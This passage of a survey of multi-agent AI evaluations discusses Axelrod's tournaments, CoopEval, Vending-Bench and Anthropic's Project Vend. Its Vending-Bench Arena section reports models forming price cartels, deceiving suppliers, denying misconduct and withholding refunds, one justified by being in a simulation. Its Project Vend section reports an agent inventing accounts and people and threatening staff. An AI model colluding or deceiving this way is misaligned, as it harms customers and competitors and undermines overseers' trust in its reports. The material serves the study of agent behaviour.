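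This is encouraging for someone designing a fixed background population, because five well-chosen opponents can largely replace 63. But Axelrod could choose the five only after the full round-robin. He also fitted the formula to the same entries whose scores it explains, so the 96% measures how well five opponents summarise that field and may overstate how well they would predict a new entrant's score.

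The formula is also much better at separating good entries from bad ones than at identifying the winner. Tit for tat scored 434.7 points per game, but the formula predicted only about 421, almost the same as for the entries that finished sixth, seventh and twelfth. Tit for tat's lead over them came from the 4% of variance that the representatives did not explain.

### A different field, a different winner

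A small example shows how the field can decide a ranking. Suppose that agent A scores 8 with cooperative co-players and 2 with exploiters, while agent B scores 6 and 5. If a fraction *q* of the co-players cooperates, their averages are

A: 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 6*q*
B: 6*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + *q*

A scores higher than B only if *q* is above 60%. With 80% cooperators, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.8. With 50%, A scores 5.0 and B scores 5.5. The agents are the same in both cases, so calling either one better is a mistake unless we also say who the co-players are.

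Axelrod knew about this problem. He had proved that no strategy is best against every opponent if future moves matter enough, and he checked his tournament result in two ways.

First, he used the representatives to construct six hypothetical tournaments. In five of them, he made one representative's influence on the scores five times as large. In the sixth, he did the same for the part of the scores that the representatives didn't explain. Tit for tat won five of the six tournaments and came second in the other, which was won by an entry that had finished 49th in the real tournament. That entry cooperated at first and then tested how much defection it could get away with, which worked very well against the representative given more weight.

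Second, he simulated future tournaments in which successful programs become more common. In this *ecological* rerun, each program's number of copies in the next generation was proportional to its current number times its score. The eighth-place program, the only one in the top fifteen that ever defected first, spread for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too. Tit for tat kept its lead throughout.

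Both checks only reshuffle the submitted programs, and the first tournament shows how much a single entry can affect the result. Leslie Downing's program, which finished tenth, estimated whether its opponent responded to its choices. It initially assumed that the opponent didn't, so it defected on its first two moves. Tit for tat's retaliation led it to cooperate, and tit for tat averaged 597 points against it. Rudy Nydegger's entry, which finished third, averaged 158 against it. Removing Downing's program from the published scores raises Nydegger's average to about 509 and lowers tit for tat's to 498, so Nydegger would have won.

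Entrants' knowledge of earlier results also changed what they submitted. Axelrod found that *tit for two tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament with an average of 532 points to tit for tat's 504. Someone submitted it to the second tournament, where it finished 24th. That tournament included programs such as Tester, which were designed to find forgiving opponents. Tester never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates. Once the pattern settles, Tester averages 4 points per move and tit for two tats averages 1.5.

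Chance also affected the rankings. Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament 25,000 times with different random seeds. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry, originally third, won about 31%. Danny Champion's entry, originally second, usually finished around twelfth. The researchers found a programming error in it but couldn't tell whether the error had affected the 1980 result. The first tournament's code is lost. In a rerun described on the mathematics blog Un peu de math, Bernard Grofman's entry won instead of tit for tat.

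Knight and colleagues then added one to four strategies from a modern library to the original field. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the possible tournaments. They attribute this to a field that suited it, because 75% of all moves were cooperative and many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with strategies like tit for tat.

Tit for tat did less well in other conditions. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, it finished behind Borufsen's entry, which came only tenth. Random errors hurt tit for tat because after one accidental defection, two copies of it keep retaliating in turn. In a tournament of all 272 strategies, Borufsen's was again the best of the original entries, but it came 16th.

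Computer-trained strategies took 11 of the top 16 places in that tournament. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) trained strategies of this kind against more than 170 known opponents, then entered them in tournaments against the same opponents. All the trained strategies won. Melting Pot's protocol forbids this kind of preparation. The result shows how well a strategy can be fitted to known opponents, but it is much weaker evidence of how the strategy would do against unfamiliar ones.

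### CoopEval: six language models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the tournament idea to language models. It pairs every model with every other and with itself, except in one game, which uses groups of three. The aim is to find out which models do well and which rule changes make cooperation last among selfish players.

The four games give each player a reason to spoil a good joint outcome:

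| Game | If all cooperate | The temptation | If all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 each | Defect alone for 3, leaving the other with 0 | 1 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 each, for both naming $5 | Name $4 for 6, leaving the other with 2 | 2 each, for both naming $2 |
| Trust Game | 10 each | The second player keeps all 20, leaving the first with 0 | 4 each |
| Public Goods (three players) | 1.5 each | Contribute nothing for 2, leaving the others with 1 each | 1 each |

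CoopEval combines each game with several *cooperation mechanisms*. One of them is repetition, where the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after every round and can see what happened in the last three rounds. If a player defects against a partner who would then defect forever, the player gets 3 points immediately and an expected 4 afterwards, for a total of 7. Continued cooperation has an expected total of 10, so even a selfish player should cooperate with such a partner.

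With reputation, players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier co-players behaved towards others.

With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than deciding for oneself, and it is better if the other player delegates too.

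With contracts, players agree to payments that depend on their actions. If each defector has to pay the other player 2 points, a player gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does.

The models design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposes one, all vote, and they play under the winning proposal. One good designer is therefore often enough for the group, and a weak model can benefit from a contract it couldn't have written.

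Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points. They ran each combination three times, which is too few to say much about any single match-up, but the whole study covers more than 50,000 decisions. To combine results across games, they rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

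| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after 1,000 steps of selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, except in the Public Goods Game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players if play is likely enough to continue and, for the reputation mechanism, if players see the fuller record. The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect how well these models use each mechanism.

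Reputation was the weakest. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all, and more information about the past reduced cooperation further. This suggests that results from repeated play with one partner may not carry over to a world where partners keep changing.

### From average payoff to fitness

The last column of the table comes from *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection that works like Axelrod's ecological rerun. In its textbook form, each type's share of the population changes at every step according to

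new share = old share × (type's average payoff / population's average payoff)

Suppose a population has equal numbers of reciprocators (who play tit for tat), defectors and unconditional cooperators. They play five-round games with CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. A reciprocator who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, an average of 0.8 per round, while the defector averages 1.4. A defector gets 3 per round against an unconditional cooperator.

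With equal shares, defectors average 1.80 per round, reciprocators 1.60 and unconditional cooperators 1.33. The population's average is 1.58, so the defectors' share grows from 33.3% to 33.3% × 1.80/1.58, or 38%. Repeating the update gives:

| Step | Reciprocators | Defectors | Unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 5 | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| 10 | 48% | 50% | 2% |
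| 20 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

The defectors do best until they run out of cooperators to exploit. Then they mostly meet one another and reciprocators, and their share shrinks.

CoopEval reports each model's payoff at the start and end of such a process. The *mean* is its average payoff over all match-ups, with every model equally common. *Fitness* is its payoff against the population that remains after 1,000 steps. In the example, defectors have the highest mean, but against a population of reciprocators they would get 1.4, while reciprocators would get 2. Unconditional cooperators would also get 2, even though they have almost disappeared, so a model can have high fitness without having survived the selection.

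Under contracts, the two measures compare as follows:

| Model | Mean | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 |

A mean above 1 is more than a player would get if everyone cooperated, so both Gemini versions were gaining at other models' expense. After selection, that surplus disappears and Claude overtakes Qwen. This fits Tewolde and colleagues' observation that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts, which mattered less once the occasional defectors had become rare. But the margins of error for these two means are almost 0.3, so the swap could be due to chance. The change was larger in the Public Goods Game with contracts, where Qwen fell from the second-best payoff to the second-worst.

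The top and bottom of the ranking moved less. Gemini did best overall, and GPT-4o usually did worst. However, two of the six entrants are versions of the same Gemini model, so in a third of its pairings Gemini meets itself or the other version. Its mean includes any benefit it gets from this. CoopEval also reports *deviation ratings*, a ranking method designed so that adding copies of an entrant doesn't affect the result. These ratings also put Gemini at or near the top under every mechanism for which they were calculated.

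Tewolde and colleagues say that selection significantly boosts cooperation, which is true of the simulated society. The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition happened because models that cooperate well with one another took over the population, not because any model learned to cooperate.

### Do language models adjust to their co-players?

Live opponents are most valuable when the players respond to one another. If an agent behaves much the same whoever it meets, replacing it with a fixed stand-in would lose very little. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

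Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability *p*. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

In one part of the study, one model played with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group's average. The best response is easy to calculate. The model should contribute nothing if its partners always give 0, because the group can't reach the target, or if they always give 4, because they reach it without the model's help. With the other two kinds of partner, it should contribute nothing if *p* is below 50% and exactly 20 units if *p* is above 50%.

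The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the best response was the equal split. As a group, they did slightly worse than a program that contributed 2 units every round regardless of what the other players did. That program would have played optimally in 20% of the games, or 30% counting those at *p* = 50%, where giving nothing is equally good.

The models still responded to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across three of the scripts, while the level of risk explained very little. Flash-Lite and Claude mostly stopped contributing once the outcome was settled, but Qwen and Grok often continued. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units in total when its partners always gave 4. The models didn't know that their partners were scripted, so some early contributions may have been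 reasonable attempts to find out what the others would do. Contributions after the outcome was settled are harder to defend, although the prompt didn't show the running total, so some may be arithmetic mistakes.

The instructions also affect how much models cooperate. Four of the five models contributed about as much as usual even when *p* was zero and there was nothing to protect. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Flash-Lite's from 20.0 to 1.4. Even with this instruction, most models still contributed about as much at low risk as at high risk. CoopEval's models had a similar instruction, which may partly explain why they defected so readily.

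This suggests that test designers could lose little by replacing some of these models with a simple reactive program, such as one that gives 2 units per round and stops when the outcome is settled. A recording of past moves would be a worse substitute because it wouldn't stop at that point. But the evidence comes from one game and five models, and the game lacks much of what an agent can adapt to in a conversation, such as promises and threats.

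Co-players can also change a result even when no player adapts. In this study, six copies of Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen tends to contribute nothing in the last round and splitting the target exactly equally leaves no margin for a missed contribution. Axelrod's entries were also fixed programs, and their ranking still depended on which other programs entered.

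### When the field changes

In a tournament, designers don't have to invent opponents. CoopEval's models played against other models that people use, which had habits nobody would have thought to write into a bot, such as Claude's generosity over contracts. Designers can keep the opponents current by adding new models as they come out.

Each new entrant also changes what the old scores mean. In the earlier example, agent A leads agent B among four cooperators and one exploiter, but B overtakes it once three more exploiters enter. A leaderboard would show A getting worse, although only its co-players have changed.

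Selection doesn't remove this dependence on the field, because the final population depends on its starting members and its assumed size. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy those who earn more. With only six agents, enough for one group, selection favoured Qwen. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth skips the last round and contributes 18. The pool stops at 118, short of the target, and if *p* is 90%, the sixth player can expect 2.2 units and the others 2.0. The sixth player has lowered everyone's expected earnings, including its own, by about 18 units, but still earns more than the players it is compared with. From seven or eight agents upwards, Flash-Lite won at moderate and high risk. Removing one of the candidates could also change the winner.

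For two-player games, researchers can solve part of the problem by publishing the score for every pairing. Anyone can then easily recalculate the results with an entrant removed or given more weight, as with Downing's program. Knight and colleagues used one large set of pairwise results to calculate the outcomes of almost 79 million hypothetical tournaments. Pairwise scores aren't enough for groups of three or six, where the result depends on the whole combination of players.

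Adding an entrant is harder when entrants are each other's co-players, because the new one has to play all the old ones, and they must still be available. The Fortran code for the entrants in Axelrod's second tournament survives, and it needed only small changes to run again after 45 years. CoopEval's code is also public, but most of its entrants are commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and nobody can run a match against a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

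## Vending-Bench and Project Vend: one job in a simulator and in a real shop

Designers can rarely check what a test scenario leaves out, because the fuller world it represents is also a simulation. Running a vending machine is an exception. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, published a simulated version of the job in February 2025. By the end of March, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had put a Claude model in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office.

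The simulator came before the shop, so this section compares two versions of one job rather than showing how an open-ended world was turned into a test. Only the simulator's second version, released after the shop opened, drew on experience with real machines.

### How the simulator works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. The simulator charges $2 a day and ends the run early if the agent can't pay for ten days in a row. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. These tasks are simple, and the benchmark tests whether a model can keep doing them for months.

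The agent can send and read emails, search the web, and check its bank balance and storage room. For physical tasks, such as filling the machine, it instructs a second agent that stands in for a human helper. Each tool use moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, so it has a notepad and two databases for storing information.

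To buy stock, the agent looks up real wholesalers and emails them. If the address exists, GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about that company from a web search. An order must include the products, quantities, delivery address and account number. The goods arrive a few days later.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o produces a reference price *p*₀, a base number of daily sales, and a price elasticity *e*, which says how strongly sales react to price. In its simplest form, the rule is

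sales = base sales × (1 + *e* × (*p* − *p*₀)/*p*₀)

where *p* is the agent's price. Suppose a soda has a reference price of $2, base sales of 6 a day and an elasticity of −1.5, and costs the agent $1. At $2, the agent sells 6 cans and makes $6. At $2.50, it sells an average of 3.75 and makes $5.63. The best price is about $2.17, which brings in $6.13. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds some random noise. A customer of this kind can stay away, but can't haggle or ask for something the machine doesn't stock.

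A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, the cash still in the machine, and any unsold stock at its wholesale price.

### Good averages and disastrous runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth averaged $2,218 and o3-mini's averaged $907, while the other seven models averaged less than $600. One person, who had five hours and no preparation, finished with $844.

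Sonnet's worst run sold nothing and ended with $476. Some of the high scores reflected hoarded stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

The failed runs usually began with the same small mistake. The agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and told its helper to stock the goods that morning, although they might not arrive until later in the day. When the helper reported an error, the models went off on tangents, where a person would have checked again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the simulator was still charging $2 a day, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened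 a supplier with legal action and over time cut its deadline from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it was using its tools but did not call them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether models failed because their memory had filled up. Across the nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day memory filled up. With nine data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75, so this is weak evidence either way. Better evidence against the memory explanation is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and that GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it more memory.

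### A harder second version

A run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs says its experience with real vending machines inspired these changes. The score is now the bank balance alone, so hoarding stock no longer raises it.

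Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances after a year, again from a start of $500:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

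Small gaps between models' averages mean little because each average comes from only five or six runs. On the leaderboard, Opus 5's balance has a range of plus or minus $2,094, far larger than its $245 lead over Opus 4.7.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. This figure estimates what is possible rather than what a typical person would earn.

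*AutoVend* (2026) introduces a related test with several vending sites. It points out that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why an agent succeeded, so someone has to read the transcripts to learn whether it bargained well or lied to its suppliers.

### Price-fixing in the Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. As in CoopEval, the entrants are one another's co-players.

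The agents' instructions matter for judging what followed. The published prompt for Vending-Bench 2 includes the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also quotes the instruction "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. The business magazine Inc. adds that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund but didn't pay it.

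In a later Arena round, described by the business outlet Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, which cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also went down to $2.14. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement. (The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.)

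Such cartels are unstable because a member can profit by undercutting the others. Suppose three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them and every customer chooses the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20. Once the others match it, each makes $6.40. The cheater therefore gains an extra $12.70 on the first day and loses 10 cents a day afterwards, unless the others retaliate with a price war.

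In all six runs of this round, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Sol still finished with the most money, about $7,400, followed by Opus with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200. Competing with rivals on the same street lowered Opus's result by about $4,200 from the $11,182 it had averaged on its own.

Models differ in how readily they collude, and newer ones are not consistently worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and showed none of their other deceptive practices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models had the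 same tendency to form cartels. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join one, and GPT-5.5 never did.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in the four games they played in the September 2026 round. But Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

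These results show that several models will collude or lie when profit is the only stated goal and nobody enforces any rules. They are weaker evidence about an agent that has been told to obey the law. Andon Labs could test such an agent by adding that instruction to the prompt and rerunning the same simulated year. The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 cited this as a reason to skip a payment to a customer.

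### The shop in the lunchroom

The real shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. Under its prompt, Claudius had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

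Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler. Claudius had an email tool, but it couldn't send real emails.

Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to help employees who asked for harmful substances. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to an employee fridge where the drink was free, even after a customer pointed this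 out.

The employees also made up requests. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without checking its costs, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. People talked it into giving out discount codes, which others later used to argue for lower prices. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off although they were nearly all of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

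On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius wrote repeatedly to Anthropic's security team.

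Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but points out that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

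### Phase two, and other offices

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) and many other changes. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. A second agent, Clothius, designed merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as CEO and set sales targets. The business also expanded to New York and London.

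The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic lists the new procedures among the most effective changes. They required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them.

The CEO agent was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, so the CEO shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

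Staff found new ways to mislead the agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual CEO.

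Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar pair of agents in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Other shops had similar problems. By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. One agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including $50 store credits. One customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and paid the $1,000 with some of that credit. Another ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent eventually estimated that it had $40 in revenue and about $493,000 in costs, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

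Elsewhere, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5. Nobody received one, because a human has to approve each purchase.

### Which failures carried over

The table compares the two versions of the job. The last column includes Andon Labs' other machines.

| Behaviour | Simulator | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false beliefs | Treating undelivered orders as delivered | Sending payments to an invented account |
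| Escalating language | Emailing the FBI over a $2 fee | Declaring a "nuclear" crisis over unpaid refunds |
| Charging too little | GPT-4o mini sold more than the human player but earned less | Selling tungsten cubes below cost |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible in version 1 | Discounts, free goods, a $1 Cybertruck |
| Refunds | Opus 4.6 withheld one | The CEO tripled them |
| Price-fixing | Several models in the Arena | No competing agent to collude with |

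The first two failures are the best evidence in the simulator's favour. In both settings, an agent got a fact about its business wrong, built on the mistake, and wrote increasingly dramatic messages when checking or waiting would have helped. This pattern had appeared in the original test before the shop opened. The match is looser than the table suggests, because the shop's agent invented a colleague called Sarah, which is a stranger error than the simulated agent's misjudging of a delivery date.

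Giving in to customers caused most of the damage in the shops. The original simulator couldn't have revealed this weakness because it modeled customers with a formula, so none could ask for a discount. Version 2 has customers who demand refunds. Designers could also add simulated hagglers with private goals, like the characters in SOTOPIA, but these would cover only the tricks designers already know. After some months, Anthropic's employees got bored with asking for discounts and moved on to onion contracts and elections, behavior that is hard to script in advance.

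On refunds, the simulated and real agents made opposite mistakes. The reports on Opus 4.6 alone would probably have made a reader worry about a shopkeeper that cheats its customers, but Claudius and its CEO were far too generous. The models and instructions were different, and "Do whatever it takes" invites harder bargaining than a request to generate profits. Human customers may also be more persuasive than simulated ones. The two sets of results can't separate these explanations.

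### What only repetition can measure

Some questions need the simulator because they require repeated runs from the same starting conditions. Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five such runs, but its worst result was $476, which shows how unreliable the model was. The real shop's first month could not be repeated. Claudius claimed to be human once in that month, which is compatible with any monthly probability of such a claim from about 2.5% to 100%.

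The simulator can also isolate causes. When Backlund and Petersson removed only the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. The simulator also allows many runs with the same rivals, which are needed to measure rates of collusion.

So much changed in the shop at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the recovery. Testing five of the changes (the new model, the new tools, the procedures, the CEO and the merchandise agent) in every combination would take 2⁵ = 32 versions of the shop. At one month each, that is more than two and a half years, during which the customers would change too. Anthropic says it also helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so the shop might have lost less money even without the improvements.

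### How much one shop can show

Claudius's shop alone is enough to show that the original test left out something important, because real customers can ruin a business in ways that the test's formula doesn't allow. But employees of an AI company who enjoy fooling a chatbot are unusual customers, and Andon Labs acknowledges that placing its machines in such offices may sacrifice some realism.

One shop can't show whether simulator scores predict real profits. Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first phase, wasn't among the nine models in the original paper. Even if Sonnet 4.5, which ran the more profitable phase, does beat it in the simulator, a test that scored models at random would put the two in the right order half the time. If five models each ran comparable shops with the same prompt and tools, a random test would match the full ranking of their profits only once in 120 tries (5! = 120).

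Agreement between version 2 and the shops would also need careful interpretation, because Andon Labs put problems from its real machines into the simulator. Finding the same problems in both is partly a result of that design. A fairer check would use shops that opened after the simulator was finished and customers who had no part in shaping it.

Andon Labs has since moved further into real business. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where a Claude-based agent has $100,000 and two human employees. The company uses the shop's results to improve its benchmarks. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses no simulator and has AI systems compete to make the most real profit from businesses they think up. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Real buyers remove the doubt about simulated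 demand, but the systems no longer do the same job, so a better result may just mean that one of them picked a luckier product.

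## The designs compared: what each keeps and what each loses

In the table below, an element is *fixed* if the same rule or policy applies in every run, even when chance affects the outcome. It is *drawn* if the designer samples it from a fixed list or population, and *open* if nothing keeps it the same from one test to the next.

| Design | Setting | Co-players | Goals | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
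| Melting Pot | Fixed | Drawn: frozen bots | Fixed: the game's rewards | Fixed: focal agents' average return |
| Concordia Contest | Fixed, with a language model as game master | Fixed in the first phase, open in the final | Fixed | Fixed: the agent's own return |
| SOTOPIA | Fixed | Characters fixed, the model playing them open | Fixed: a private goal for each character | Fixed: instructions for an LLM judge |
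| GovSim | Fixed | Open: usually copies of the tested model | Fixed | Fixed: several group measures |
| Strategies written as code | Fixed | Drawn: stored programs | Fixed: an assigned attitude | Fixed: the group's average reward |
| Axelrod's tournaments | Fixed | Open: the other entries | Fixed | Fixed: average points |
| CoopEval | Games fixed, contracts and mediators open | Open: the other models | Fixed | Fixed: payoffs before and after selection |
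| Vending-Bench (first version) | Rules fixed, web pages about suppliers open | Fixed: simulated suppliers and customers | Fixed | Fixed: net worth |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Fixed | Open: rival models | Fixed | Fixed: each agent's own money |
| Project Vend | Open | Open: staff and customers | Fixed: make a profit | Open: profits and reported incidents |

The goal is the only element that every design fixes, and all except Project Vend also fix the scoring rule. A score needs a definition of success, so none of these designs can show what agents would pursue if nobody gave them a goal.

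The designs differ most in their co-players. Melting Pot's bots and the stored programs stay the same for years, so researchers can compare a new agent with an old one. Testing a new model in GovSim, however, replaces all five fishers.

Every design lets co-players react to the tested agent, though Vending-Bench's original customers respond to little more than prices and product variety. None of the tests lets co-players learn, in the sense of changing their policy. A GovSim villager can remember a greedy neighbour for months, but the next run starts without that memory. Project Vend's human customers did learn while the shop was running, as did the people who entered Axelrod's tournaments, between one tournament and the next.

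All the designs can record behaviour their authors didn't foresee, but it rarely shows up in the main score. People discovered the rota in GPT-5 Mini's programs and the emails to the FBI by reading code and transcripts. Designs that use free text leave the most room for such behaviour.

### Co-players that stop adapting

An agent tested with frozen co-players can be penalised for trying to improve on what its partners already do. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents for games with several possible conventions. When some conventions earn higher rewards than others, its agents first test whether the partner will switch to a better one. They did 10–50% better than other methods with partners that adapt, and up to 5% worse with partners that never change convention.

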